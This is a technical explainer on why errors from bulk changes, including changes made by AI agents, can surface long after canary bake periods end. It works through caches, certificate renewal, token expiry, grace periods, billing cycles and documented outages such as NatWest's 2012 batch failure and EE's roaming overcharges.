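# Delayed effects of bulk changes by AI agents, and how long to wait before widening them

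## Canaries, bake time and errors that arrive late

A bulk change applies one kind of edit to many items, such as accounts, records, servers or policies. Companies have long made bulk changes with scripts and administration tools, and they can now use AI agents too. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as editing settings or running commands. If an operator asks an agent to move every small-business customer to a new price plan, the agent can look up the accounts, work out the edit for each and make thousands of edits in minutes, so a mistake can affect thousands of accounts just as quickly.

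The usual protection is to change a small share of the items, watch them for a while, and change the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This catches errors that do damage at once. But some errors do damage only later, for example when a stored copy of data expires, monthly invoices go out, or a deletion policy takes effect, and the wait may be long over by then.

Most of what engineers have published about such waits concerns software releases and settings changes made by people or conventional automation at large technology companies. There is much less evidence about changes made by AI agents. The older experience still applies to delays set by a schedule, such as a certificate's expiry date or a monthly billing cycle, because the schedule is the same whoever made the change.

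### The canary and its control group

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large services, defines canarying as deploying a change to only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating how it does there. Without the evaluation, the process is only a slow rollout. The items that receive the change are called the canary, after the birds that miners carried underground because gas overcame them sooner than it overcame people. The items still on the old version or setting are the control group.

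A control group is necessary because error rates vary even when nothing has been changed. People use a business service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday, so comparing the day after a change with the day before may show a difference that the change didn't cause. Comparing the canary with the control over the same hours removes most of these unrelated differences. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* that such comparisons work better than fixed limits for faults that develop slowly or vary with traffic, because daily and weekly swings no longer set off alarms.

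The operator also has to measure the two groups separately. In Google's worked example, a faulty release fails 20% of its requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so the service's overall error rate is 1%. That can pass for background noise on a company-wide dashboard, but the fault is obvious when the same figures are split by version.

Writers on AI agents recommend much the same routine. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, has the agent stage a change, run a canary and validate the result before widening the change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers the related problem of agents that modify their own configuration. It lists limits an operator can put on a trial, including caps on tool calls, the kinds of data within reach and running time, as well as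 the number of users exposed. For agents that can modify records, it suggests that a live trial may be unsuitable. Instead, a human could approve each action, or the agent could run in shadow mode, working out its actions without carrying them out.

### Bake time and promotion

Bake time is the period between changing one group of items and changing the next, during which people or monitors watch the first group. Promotion is the decision to extend the change from the canary to more items. AWS's *Amazon ECS canary deployments*, the manual for a feature of Amazon's cloud platform, describes the simplest arrangement, in which the system sends a tenth of the traffic to the new version, waits, and then sends the rest in one step. Larger rollouts go through several groups, with a bake after each.

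Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), explained the reason for waiting in a 2020 article that AWS (2021) reprinted in comments to the US standards agency NIST. Some harm is what Liguori calls "slow burning", meaning that it does not show during the deployment, especially when the service is quiet. A pipeline that promotes a change immediately can damage several regions of the world before the first one shows any sign of trouble. Microsoft gives a related reason for bake time in Azure, its cloud platform. Office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening, and a change should be exposed to both groups before it goes further.

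Both explanations assume that use exposes the fault. This is mostly reasonable for new program code, since each request runs some of the code, and enough varied requests will run nearly all of it. But a setting on a customer's account sits in a database until some process reads it, and that process may run only once a month. If a billing setting is read only when monthly invoices go out, more traffic before then won't expose an error in it.

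Google advises that a canary for a system that processes long jobs, such as video encoding, should last at least as long as one unit of work. For encoding, that could mean hours. If the same rule applied to a change to billing plans, the unit of work would be a billing cycle, so the canary would last at least a month.

Teams usually widen a rollout when they have seen no sign of trouble. Under Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices*, a rollout continues if users report no problems and every health indicator stays green for the whole bake time. Microsoft also advises watching usage figures, because a lack of complaints may only mean that customers have stopped using a feature. This helps catch faults that have already begun to do harm, but not those that haven't, because usage still looks normal.

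### Onset, detection and repair

"How late did the error show up?" can mean two things, and the remedies differ. The sequence runs as follows:

**change** → *onset delay* → **first harm** → *detection delay* → **someone notices** → *repair time* → **harm ends**

Onset delay is the time from a change to the first harm it causes. Detection delay is the time from that first harm until a person or monitor detects it. Repair time is the time from detection until the harm is repaired. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* calls detection delay "time to detect" and measures it from when customers can first see the impact, even if the company's own monitoring missed it.

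Most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within an hour of a rollout, according to *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which describes Microsoft's system for monitoring rollouts there. But the system detected one fault more than 32 hours after deployment, and another crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after deployment. In a later post about Gandalf, Microsoft wrote that some latent issues take several days to appear.

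These numbers are reassuring for infrastructure software, but not for account settings. Gandalf's slower, more thorough analysis covers a 30-day window, and its scoring gives the most weight to faults that closely follow a rollout. Both choices suit a system that has to identify which one of hundreds of daily rollouts caused a fault, but a fault that appeared six weeks after its rollout would have had little chance of being counted.

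Harm can go undetected for a long time even when it starts immediately. Conference slides that USENIX published in 2021 describe "slow bleeds", in which one system stops updating a set of data, or corrupts it, and other systems keep reading it. The loss on any single day is too small to stand out, and weeks or months can pass before anyone notices. A longer bake time helps little here unless someone also monitors the right metric. But even the best monitoring cannot detect harm that has not started.

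People used to software releases can easily underestimate the work of repair, because they can usually undo a release by reinstalling the previous version. An agent's edits to accounts trigger other actions, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* points out that rolling back a configuration does not undo irreversible effects outside it. For example, restoring the old billing plan does not recall an invoice that has already been sent, and restoring the old retention period does not recover deleted records.

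### Three kinds of delayed fault

Delayed faults differ in what ends the delay, and this decides how much warning a canary can give.

An *elapsed-time fault* appears a fixed time after each item is changed. If an agent replaces an account's access token (the credential a customer's software presents to connect) with one that lasts seven days, the connection fails on day seven. The canary accounts got their tokens first, so they fail ahead of the other accounts by exactly the bake time. If the bake time is shorter than the delay, the canaries fail only after the change has been promoted to the other accounts. Their failure can still be useful, but only as a warning that the other accounts are about to fail too.

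A *calendar fault* appears on a particular date or in a particular run, regardless of when the item was changed. If an agent enters a wrong price on the 3rd or the 20th, the customer sees it on the same invoice on the 1st. Unless that date falls within the bake time, the canary fails at the same time as everything promoted after it and gives no early warning.

A *trigger-dependent fault* stays hidden until another event or change triggers it. Li and colleagues mention a faulty update to an Azure software plugin that deleted a folder. The deletion caused no trouble until a customer's later update touched that folder. With faults like this, the first failure may occur outside the canary, and no set waiting period is sure to reveal the problem. The fault is also hard to trace, because the triggering change is more recent and looks like the cause. In this case, Gandalf attributed the failure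 to the customer's update.

Some faults, such as memory leaks, fit none of these descriptions neatly. A program with a leak uses more and more memory until it crashes. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) uses this example because the crash is delayed by nature. A leak resembles an elapsed-time fault, except that the delay depends on how heavily people use the program. Anyone measuring memory use can see the leak growing before the crash.

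### One hundred accounts out of ten thousand

A hypothetical company with 10,000 customer accounts has revised its standard contract. It asks an AI agent to update three settings on every account to match: the billing plan, the lifetime of access tokens and how long the company keeps customer data. The agent changes 100 accounts at ten in the morning on Tuesday the 3rd. The operators watch those accounts for 24 hours and use the other 9,900 as the control group. That wait is cautious by some standards, because AWS's *CanaryConfiguration* allows at most 24 hours for this step and defaults to ten minutes.

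The agent got all three settings wrong. It chose a per-user billing plan where the contract has a flat fee, and the invoices go out on the 1st of the month. It set the token lifetime to seven days where the contract allows ninety, and the seven days start immediately because saving the setting on this platform issues a new token. It set data retention to 30 days instead of 365, and a job deletes expired data every Sunday night.

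At ten on Wednesday the operators look at their dashboards. All 100 edits went through without an error message. Customers' software connects normally, since the tokens are one day old. The accounts hold as much data as they did on Monday, nobody has received a bill, and nobody has complained. The canary and the control match on every chart. A check that reads the settings back would also pass, because it would find the values the agent entered.

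A larger canary would not have helped. Larger samples make small effects easier to detect, but no account has been harmed by hour 24, so the charts would look the same even with 5,000 accounts in the first group.

So the operators promote the change, and within minutes the agent has edited the remaining 9,900 accounts.

| Error | First harm to the 100 canary accounts | First harm to the other 9,900 | Kind of fault |
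|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention | Sunday the 8th | Sunday the 8th | Calendar |
| Token lifetime | Tuesday the 10th | Wednesday the 11th | Elapsed-time |
| Billing plan | 1st of next month | 1st of next month | Calendar |

People notice the errors in a different order again. They notice the token failures first, because data transfers stop on Tuesday morning and customers telephone. The company then has one day to find the cause before transfers stop for everybody else. The invoice errors take longer to notice, as some customers query the amount and others pay it. The deleted data may not be missed until a customer needs a record from last spring, perhaps for an audit, and whether anyone can still restore it by then depends on what copies the company keeps.

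A canary limits how many items are harmed only if the harm appears before promotion. In this case, it would have limited each error to 100 accounts if the damage had come on the first day. The damage came later, so the canary's only benefit was whatever the operators could do with one day's notice about the tokens.

Telling the operators to wait longer is also not enough. A bake that ran past Sunday would have covered the deletion job, but it would have exposed the error only if someone had compared how much data the job removed from each group. A bake of just over a week would have caught the tokens. To see the invoices, the operators would have had to hold the change at 100 accounts until the 1st of the following month, even though the agent makes the edit in a few minutes.

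## Expiring caches, certificates, tokens and grace periods

In the example of the 10,000 accounts, the wrong token lifetime did no harm for a week because the new tokens worked until they expired. Many delays arise similarly, except that the system is using something it obtained before the change. It holds a copy of a record, a certificate or a credential that it may use until a set time. If somebody then makes a faulty edit to the original, or breaks the process that replaces the copy, the service keeps running normally until the copy expires. The system then tries to get a replacement and runs into the error.

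Until that happens, the canary is not yet testing the change. Its healthy charts reflect the old record or credential, and would look the same if the new one were missing.

### Caches

A cache keeps copies of data so that a system need not fetch the original for every request. The time to live (TTL) is how long it may use a copy before fetching it again. Take a cache whose copies all have a TTL of 24 hours, and suppose that it filled them at independent times, as users happened to ask for each item. At the moment of a change some copies are minutes old and others nearly a day old, with every age equally common. Their remaining lives are therefore spread evenly between zero and 24 hours too. After a time *t*, the share of copies that the cache has refreshed is

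**share refreshed = *t* / TTL**, up to a maximum of 1.

If cached copies last 24 hours and expire at evenly spread times, about 4% of them (1/24) will expire during a one-hour wait after a change. Half will expire within 12 hours, and all within 24.

The effect looks even smaller on a chart. If the new record breaks every request that reads it, and each copy gets similar traffic, the error rate climbs from zero to 4% during the first hour and averages about 2%. If the record breaks only one request in twenty, the average is about 0.1%, which is easy to mistake for noise. An operator who notices the 4% can also mistake it for a small fault, even though every request will fail once all the copies have expired.

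An incident in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.de into network addresses, shows how errors can keep rising after a faulty change. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, cache the answers. On 5 May 2026 the registry for Germany's .de names began publishing faulty digital signatures while replacing a signing key, and resolvers that check signatures had to reject them. *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, by Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, reports that errors at the public resolver run by Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, jumped at once, then rose steadily for three hours as cached records expired.

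Such a curve is hard to read for two reasons. Software retries failed lookups, often three or more times, so the error count overstated the harm. Cloudflare's resolver also serves expired copies when it cannot fetch fresh ones, which kept the number of successful answers fairly stable throughout the incident. Without those copies, the number would have fallen from the start. The feature protects users, but it can also keep a fault partly hidden for longer than one TTL.

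Undoing a change also takes full effect only after caches expire. Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* describes how the messaging company added DNS signatures to slack.com in September 2021. The engineers waited three hours, ran checks, and then published a record that made resolvers verify the signatures. Some users could no longer connect. The engineers withdrew the record, saw no improvement for nearly an hour, and removed the signatures too.

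That made things much worse. Resolvers could keep the withdrawn record for 24 hours, so they were still looking for signatures that no longer existed. The engineers had believed that resolvers didn't cache this record. The *t*/TTL formula would not have helped them much either, because it assumes cached copies of every age. Slack had published the record only that day, so no resolver that kept it for the full 24 hours would have dropped it yet. The outage affected less than 1% of online users but lasted a day.

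### Certificates

A website's certificate is a signed file that lets browsers confirm they have reached the right server. Browsers reject it after it expires, so most sites run software that renews it automatically beforehand. In *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, suggests renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime.

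Changes to servers and settings are more likely to break a certificate's renewal, for example by deleting a DNS name that the renewal process has to reach, than to damage the certificate in use. That certificate is already signed and loaded, so it seldom stops working before it expires. The delay therefore depends on how old the certificate was on the day of the change.

For a 90-day certificate renewed on day 60, that age, *a*, is between 0 and 60 days, because a working renewal process would have replaced any older certificate.

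- The first renewal attempt fails 60 − *a* days after the change, so between 0 and 60 days.
- The certificate expires 90 − *a* days after the change, so users see the failure between 30 and 90 days.

The failed renewal attempt always comes 30 days before the certificate expires, so a 24-hour bake cannot catch the expiry. For a single certificate, the bake has a one-in-sixty chance of catching the failed attempt, if someone is watching for it.

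The Bazel project, which makes a widely used tool for building software, published a postmortem of an outage caused by an expired certificate (Bazel, 2026). On 30 October 2025 the team removed the DNS name of a website it no longer used. A shared 90-day certificate still covered that name, and the renewal process needed to reach every name on the certificate. Renewal began failing around 26 November, and nobody received a notification. The certificate expired on 26 December, taking down the sites from which most users' builds downloaded their files for about 13 hours.

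The dates fit the arithmetic, with renewal failing 27 days after the change and users affected after 57 days. A single alert in the month between would have been enough, and the team had planned such alerts after an earlier outage but never set them up. Surfing Complexity's *The dangers of SSL certificates* (2025) points out that the renewal system that failed was automated, and that expired certificates also cause outages at companies with automation.

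The change at Bazel was a single deletion made by people. An AI agent asked to delete thousands of unused DNS names could make the same mistake on many certificates at once. Each deletion would look harmless because nobody uses the name, and customers in the canary group would see no expired certificate for at least a month.

Monitoring catches an expired certificate only if it is set to report certificate errors. An incident report filed with Mozilla in 2026 describes a renewal system that had automatically installed a new version of a program it relied on, with incompatible commands. Monitors were watching all six test websites, but on the sites that were supposed to have valid certificates they were set to "ignore SSL errors", which made sense for test sites with deliberately expired certificates. Staff discovered the problem 23 days after the expiry, adding a detection delay to the onset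 delay.

### Shorter certificate lifetimes

Certificate lifetimes are getting shorter, which changes these calculations. The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the limits. Under its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt issues 90-day certificates by default, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026. It also offers six-day certificates, which a team could use to test renewal sooner.

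The table assumes renewal at two thirds of the lifetime. The last two columns count days from the change that broke renewal.

| Certificate lifetime | Where it applies | Renewal day | First failed renewal | Users see the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | Industry maximum since 15 March 2026 | 133 | 0–133 | 67–200 |
| 100 days | Industry maximum from 15 March 2027 | 67 | 0–67 | 33–100 |
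| 90 days | Let's Encrypt's current default | 60 | 0–60 | 30–90 |
| 47 days | Industry maximum from 15 March 2029 | 31 | 0–31 | 16–47 |

Failures appear sooner with 47-day certificates than with 90-day ones, but still long after a bake of a day or two has ended. There is also less time for repair, because a 47-day certificate expires 16 days after the first failed renewal, compared with 30 days for a 90-day certificate.

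The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) justifies the timetable on the grounds that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely those facts are to have changed. All four browser makers that voted supported the ballot, as did 25 of the 30 issuers. The other five issuers abstained.

The same ballot also limits how long a certificate authority may reuse a domain check. Before issuing a certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, and it can reuse the result for later renewals. A renewal can therefore succeed even after a change that would make a new check fail. With certificate lifetime and reuse both limited to 398 days, an authority could issue a certificate on the last day of the reuse period, and the problem could stay hidden for almost 800 days. By March 2029, the reuse limit will fall to 10 days and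 the longest delay to 57 days. Let's Encrypt currently reuses a check for 30 days and will cut this to seven hours in 2028. Until then, an engineer who forces an early renewal as a test may see it succeed only because Let's Encrypt reused an earlier check.

Shortening certificate lifetimes also has delayed effects. Let's Encrypt will cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027 and to 45 on 16 February 2028, and it warns that renewing every 60 days will then be too slow. A script that renews every 60 days would get through 2027 with four days to spare at each renewal, so its owner could easily conclude that it is ready for shorter certificates. After the 2028 change, the script might take up to 60 days to get its first 45-day certificate, and the site would fail 45 days after that. The outages would therefore begin between 1 April and the end of May 2028, and each would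 last 15 days unless someone stepped in.

A participant in *New lifespan is going to be 47 days instead of 90*, a thread on the Let's Encrypt community forum, does the same calculation for 47-day certificates and gets a gap of 13 days. Another notes that software set to renew 30 days before expiry would keep working but would renew every 17 days. This leaves more time for repairs than the two-thirds rule but requires more frequent renewals.

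### Tokens and credential rotation

Access tokens can delay the effect of a change to an account's permissions. Many services accept a token if its signature is genuine and it has not expired, without looking up the account again. A token issued before the change therefore keeps its old permissions until the customer's software exchanges it for a new one, usually shortly before it expires. A mistake in the new permissions can go unnoticed for up to the lifetime of the token, which might be an hour or ninety days.

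Companies also rotate the long-lived credentials that their systems use to connect to each other. They usually create a new credential, install it, and then revoke the old one. Both work during the overlap so that the service never loses its connection. But if the installation fails, the service keeps running on the old credential, and nobody can detect the failure from its performance.

Jones's *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* describes an outage of this kind in R2, Cloudflare's file storage service. The part of R2 that handles customers' requests needs a credential to reach the storage behind it. At 20:19 UTC, engineers tried to install a new credential in production but left out the option that named the production system, so the command installed it on a development copy. At 20:37, believing that production had switched to the new credential, they deleted the old one. The deletion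 took time to spread through the storage systems, so R2 did not begin to fail until 21:38.

In the 18 minutes between the installation and the deletion, the engineers could not learn anything about the new credential from R2's availability, because production was still using the old one, which worked. Checking which credential production was using would have exposed the error, but waiting longer, even 18 days, would not have. Cloudflare now logs the last characters of the credential's identifier, and engineers must confirm that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one.

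The old credentials were then revoked slowly, so the service appeared healthy for another hour. Because the decline was gradual, the engineers suspected that the new credentials were slow to spread, and at 22:30 they installed another set on the same wrong system. They found the cause at 22:36 and restored service nine minutes later. By then all writes had been failing for over an hour. Only about 35% of reads failed, because a cache in front of the storage was still supplying copies.

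As Jones writes, this was human error, but an AI agent running the same commands could leave out the same option. Its speed would also make the hour of slow revocation more dangerous. An agent rotating credentials for hundreds of services could delete all the old ones before the first service failed.

### Grace periods

A grace period gives people time to comply with a new rule or limit before the system enforces it. An error in the rule, or in the data it relies on, does no harm until enforcement starts.

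Google's outage of 14 December 2020 began with a change made in October. The company was moving its User ID Service to a new system for managing quotas, which limit the computing resources each service may use. The User ID Service holds a unique identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that keep people logged in. Google said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that engineers had registered the service with the new quota system but left parts of the old one in place, and that these parts reported the service's usage as zero.

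Nothing happened at first because a grace period delayed the enforcement of quotas, according to IT World Canada. When the period ended on 14 December, the automated quota system cut the service's allowance because its usage appeared to be zero. The service could then no longer keep its account data up to date. For security reasons, it rejects requests when its data is outdated, according to SiliconANGLE (2020), so people could not log in. Google's safety checks against unintended quota changes did not stop this one.

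The outage lasted 47 minutes. GitLab, a software company that depends on Google's cloud, kept an incident record titled *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available*. It reports that Google identified a likely fix at 12:08 UTC, turned off quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22, and did the same everywhere at 12:27. The five-minute wait before widening the fix was reasonable because turning off enforcement takes effect almost immediately.

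Waiting a comparable time and watching for login failures would not have caught the October change, because the failures did not begin until December, between six and eleven weeks later. But the reported usage was wrongly zero from the start, and anyone who compared it with the service's actual traffic in October could have seen that one of the two was wrong.

If each account's grace period starts when that account is changed, an error in the new limit is an elapsed-time fault, and the canary accounts can reveal it before it affects the rest. If enforcement starts for everyone on one date, it is a calendar fault, and the canary gives no warning because the error affects every changed account at once.

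### When a bulk change starts all the timers together

Suppose the hypothetical company's 10,000 tokens last ninety days, as the contract allows, and customers first connected at many different times. About 111 tokens come up for renewal each day, or roughly five an hour. If an agent reissues all of them within one hour, none expires for the next ninety days, and then all 10,000 expire within one hour.

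This can cause trouble even if the agent made no mistake. A server that normally issues five replacement tokens an hour suddenly has to issue 10,000, and it may fail under the load. If something has broken the renewal process in the meantime, all the customers lose their connection within the hour. With staggered tokens, only about 1% would lose it on the first day, and staff could repair the process before most of the others were affected.

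The bunching also repeats, because tokens renewed in the same hour will expire in the same hour ninety days later. An operator can break it up by having the agent randomize the lifetimes. Lifetimes between 80 and 90 days, for instance, would spread the next renewals over ten days, at about a thousand a day.

A bulk change can make the cache calculation wrong in the same way. If a change causes a cache with a 24-hour TTL to refill completely within an hour, none of its copies will expire for most of the next day. An error introduced just after the refill would show up in 0% of copies during a one-hour bake, instead of 4%. Once the copies began to expire, the error would reach all of them within about an hour.

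Guðmundsson describes a failure of this sort in Cloudflare's resolver in *1.1.1.1 lookup failures on October 4, 2023*. The resolver's servers keep a copy of the root zone, the directory at the top of the DNS. On 21 September, the managers of the root zone added a new type of record that Cloudflare's software could not read. The software rejected each new version of the zone, and many servers kept using the copy from before the change. Because these servers all held the same version, its signatures expired on all of them at once, at 07:00 UTC on 4 October. At the peak, 15% of all queries got an error, compared with about 3% normally.

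The outage did not affect servers that Cloudflare had happened to restart during those two weeks. The restart had cleared the old copy from memory, and when these servers could not load the new one, they queried the root servers directly. Guðmundsson writes that an alert about stale copies would have prevented the outage. It could have fired within a day or so, since new versions normally come out twice a day.

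### When the timers were already running

The canary accounts fail first only if the change starts their timers. If the timers were already running, items fail in order of how much time they have left, and the canary accounts may be anywhere in that order.

Suppose the agent leaves the existing tokens alone but mistakenly removes a permission that customers' software needs to renew them. Each ninety-day token works until it expires. In a canary of 100 accounts watched for one day, an average of about 1.1 tokens expire, but the chance that none does is (89/90)¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. So about a third of the time, the operators see no failures and extend the change to all the accounts. About 111 tokens then fail each day, and on average only one of them belongs to the canary. The first complaint will probably come from a customer whose account the agent changed an hour ago.

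A larger canary helps here, unlike in the earlier example. With 500 accounts, the chance that no token expires in a day falls below half a percent. Choosing accounts by expiry date works better than adding more. If the operators put 100 accounts whose tokens expire that day in the canary, all 100 fail during the bake.

Certificates follow the same pattern, with an extra delay before customers are affected. If an agent breaks renewal for 100 canary certificates of mixed ages, each valid for 90 days and due for renewal on day 60, there is about an 81% chance that at least one renewal fails within a day. That certificate stays valid for another 30 days, so customers won't notice the failure and operators will learn of it only from the renewal logs. If operators miss it and extend the change to 10,000 certificates, about half of those will have failed to renew by the time customers outside the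 canary see their first browser warning.

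## Scheduled jobs and billing cycles

Many account settings take effect only when a scheduled job reads them. A scheduled job is a program that runs at set times, such as every night to update balances or every month to draw up invoices. If someone changes a setting just after a run, the change takes nearly a full cycle to take effect, which is a day for a nightly job, up to 31 days for a monthly one and a year for an annual one.

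Jobs also read each other's output. For example, a nightly job may add up each customer's usage, and a monthly job may turn the totals into invoices. A wrong setting could alter a stored total on the first night, weeks before a customer sees the error on a bill.

Banks do much of their bookkeeping in nightly runs, and a program called a batch scheduler puts the jobs in the right order. *Final Notice* (2014), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank £42 million, describes how staff upgraded the scheduler for NatWest and Ulster Bank on Sunday 17 June 2012. Jobs began to fail only on Monday evening, during the first full run. A waiting period that ended on Monday afternoon would have missed the problem.

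Staff got through Monday night by re-running the failed jobs by hand. Going back to the old version on Tuesday did far more damage. They had tested going back from version 2 but had installed version 2A, whose extra patch made it incompatible with the old version. Many jobs disappeared from the queues. By Thursday Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, and the runs for different days were interfering with each other. The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers, and most of Ulster Bank's systems did not recover until 10 July.

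RBS's own accounts ran on a separate scheduler but were also disrupted, because some of their updates needed data from the other two banks. An operator who had used RBS as the control group would have seen problems in both groups and might have blamed something other than the upgrade.

### From plan code to refund

In the example of the 10,000 accounts, the agent chose a per-user billing plan where the contract has a flat fee. Suppose that the flat fee is $500 a month and the per-user price is $20. The agent edits the plan code on Tuesday the 3rd of a 30-day month, and the error then passes through these stages:

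| Stage | Days since the edit | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent edits the plan code | 0 | The plan on the account against the signed contract |
| Billing system counts users | 0–28 | The charge so far against the flat fee |
| Billing system announces the next invoice | 25 | The expected amount against last month's |
| Billing system drafts the invoice | 28 | The same comparison, on the actual invoice |
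| Billing system takes payment | 28 | The amount collected from each account |
| Customer complains | 28–118 | Billing queries from the canary and the control group |
| Company refunds, or customer disputes the payment with the bank | After the complaint | Refunds and disputes in each group |

All the information needed to catch the error exists on day 0, but the check has to use something other than the agent's reading of the contract, because that reading caused the error.

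A monitor that watches only total revenue could miss the error even after the invoices go out. A customer with 40 users pays $800, $300 too much, and a customer with 10 users pays $200, $300 too little. If there are equal numbers of each, the errors cancel out and total revenue does not change. The customers who pay too little also have no reason to complain.

Sellers can have little time to correct an invoice before payment. The payments company Stripe creates each invoice as a draft, which the seller can edit. With automatic collection, it waits one hour after the seller's software acknowledges the draft, then attempts payment. If no acknowledgement arrives within 72 hours, it goes ahead anyway. Once an invoice is final, the seller cannot change most of its details, according to Stripe. One person could skim 100 drafts in an hour, at 36 seconds each, but not 10,000. Sellers can set a longer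 grace period, and an operator could do so for the first invoices after a bulk change.

Stripe can also send notice of an invoice some days before creating it. Piano, which sells subscription software, recommends three days' notice and advises stopping collection if the invoice is invalid. This is the day-25 check in the table.

How the agent changes the plan can also affect the delay. According to Stripe's *Subscription invoices*, the first invoice of a new subscription becomes final immediately if the customer pays automatically. An agent that creates new subscriptions instead of editing the existing ones could produce wrong invoices on the first day. No draft period would protect the customers, but the error would show during a 24-hour bake, which would limit the damage to 100 accounts.

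Customers can take months to complain about a billing error. In a case handled by CCTS, Canada's telecoms complaints body, the provider's terms gave customers 90 days to report an error, after which the charge counted as accepted. In the example, a customer who took the full 90 days would complain on day 118, after at least two more wrong invoices had gone out. The same provider could bill for usage up to six months late, so an error in a usage charge might not appear on the first invoice.

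### A change in 2008 and wrong bills in 2014

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined the mobile operator EE £2.7 million for two billing errors. Its *Notification of contravention of General Condition 11* (2017) traces the first error to a change that had caused no harm for almost six years.

In the summer of 2008 EE, then trading as T-Mobile, asked the company that relayed its roaming call records to remove the UK dialling code, 44, from certain short numbers, including 150 for customer services. The records then arrived as "00150", and EE's billing system treated the 1 as the US dialling code. Customers calling from elsewhere in Europe still paid the right amount, because EE charged the same for calls to the UK and the US.

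On 1 July 2014, EE cut its price for calls within Europe to 19 pence a minute to comply with EU rules, and raised its price for calls to the US to 120 pence. From then on, it charged customers the US price when they rang 150 from another European country. EE found out on 21 January 2015, when a customer complained. Its first repair, in April, fixed only some of the calls, and the overcharging continued until 20 July.

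The onset delay was therefore almost six years, the detection delay 204 days and the repair time 180 days. No practical bake period in 2008 would have lasted until the 2014 price change. But the records were wrong from the start, and Ofcom concluded that EE should have found the discrepancy by checking how the 2008 change had worked. EE's tests before the price change also included no calls to 150.

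EE overcharged at least 32,145 customers by about £245,700, or less than £8 each on average. Ofcom notes that people tend to take their phone bills on trust, which may help explain why almost seven months passed before a complaint exposed the error.

The delay also made refunds harder. EE kept detailed call records for only 90 days, so by the day of the complaint it had lost those for roughly the first 114 days of overcharging. It then failed to preserve the rest. EE later identified many of the customers from copies of old bills, but 6,905 never got their money back.

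The second error shows that checking real bills can find faults that testing before launch misses. In November 2015 EE was meant to stop charging for calls and texts to 150 across Europe. Before the launch, testers made 695 calls and sent 417 texts without finding a fault. Twelve days after the launch, EE found that it was still charging customers for some calls and texts to the number. Ofcom credits the discovery to checks on live billing that EE had introduced that March, after the first error. EE still had the call records, and it refunded all 7,674 customers it had identified. The average overcharge was 29 pence, so without the checks it might have been a long time before anyone complained.

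### Jobs that crash, stop running or write the wrong output

A job that crashes usually leaves an error message, which can trigger an alert. At NatWest, staff noticed the failed jobs the same evening. A job that no longer runs leaves no message, and one that runs normally on a wrong setting reports success, as EE's billing system presumably did every month.

A scheduled job can stop running for more than a year. Vodafone normally disconnected a pay-as-you-go SIM card within a day once it had gone unused for 270 days. Ofcom's *Notification of Contravention of General Conditions 23 and 11* (2016) describes how these disconnections stopped working while Vodafone was moving customers to a new billing system. Customers who came back to an old phone could then pay for credit at a cash machine and get a receipt, but the credit never reached their accounts. Over 17 months, 10,452 customers lost about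 £150,000 in total. The supplier of the cash-machine service reported missing credit early on, but Vodafone's staff did not follow this up properly.

Sometimes no customer is waiting for the output that goes missing. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) had to report certain cash deposits to the country's financial-crime agency. After an unrelated software update in late 2012, its deposit machines stopped creating these reports. CBA (2017) says the machines resumed creating them correctly in September 2015. In a later settlement notice, CBA (2018) admitted filing 53,506 reports late.

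Ofgem's *E.ON Next pay £14.5m for prepayment billing failures* describes a billing-system error that left almost 250,000 accounts at a British energy supplier without a final bill on time between February 2021 and September 2023. The supplier reported the problem itself, which led to the discovery of the same error at a competitor, Octopus Energy. Octopus had gone about seven years without finding the error, which had affected more than 34,000 of its accounts since 2016, according to Ofgem's *Octopus Energy pays £1.5million for prepayment meter billing errors*.

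An agent's bulk edit could cause a similar gap. Suppose the monthly invoicing job selects every account whose plan code is on an approved list, and the agent writes a code that is not on the list. The job skips those accounts, invoices all the others and finishes with a success status, so a monitor that counts errors would not detect the problem. To find the gap, the operators would have to compare the number of invoices in each group with the number of accounts due one, which they could do only after the job had run.

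To catch wrong invoices on the per-user plan, somebody has to use the contracts to work out the correct amounts for a sample of customers and compare them with the amounts invoiced. Counting the invoices would not help, since every customer gets one.

### Month ends, clock changes and leap days

Some code runs only on unusual dates. If an agent edits a setting on 2 January and only the quarter-end job reads it, the edit has no effect until 31 March, 88 days later in an ordinary year. Clock changes can also disrupt schedules. British clocks skip 1:30 a.m. when they go forward in March and repeat it when they go back in October, so a job set for 1:30 local time may be skipped or run twice unless the scheduler allows for this. If the job takes payments, the second run could charge customers again.

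A leap-day fault can stay hidden for almost four years. On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps around New Zealand stopped working because of what the supplier of their payment software called a "leap year glitch" (The Financial Express, *'Leap year glitch' shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps*, 2024). Card payments were down for more than ten hours, according to the NZ Herald. Like other calendar faults, it hit all the affected companies on the same day, and only a trial that included a real or simulated leap day could have exposed it beforehand.

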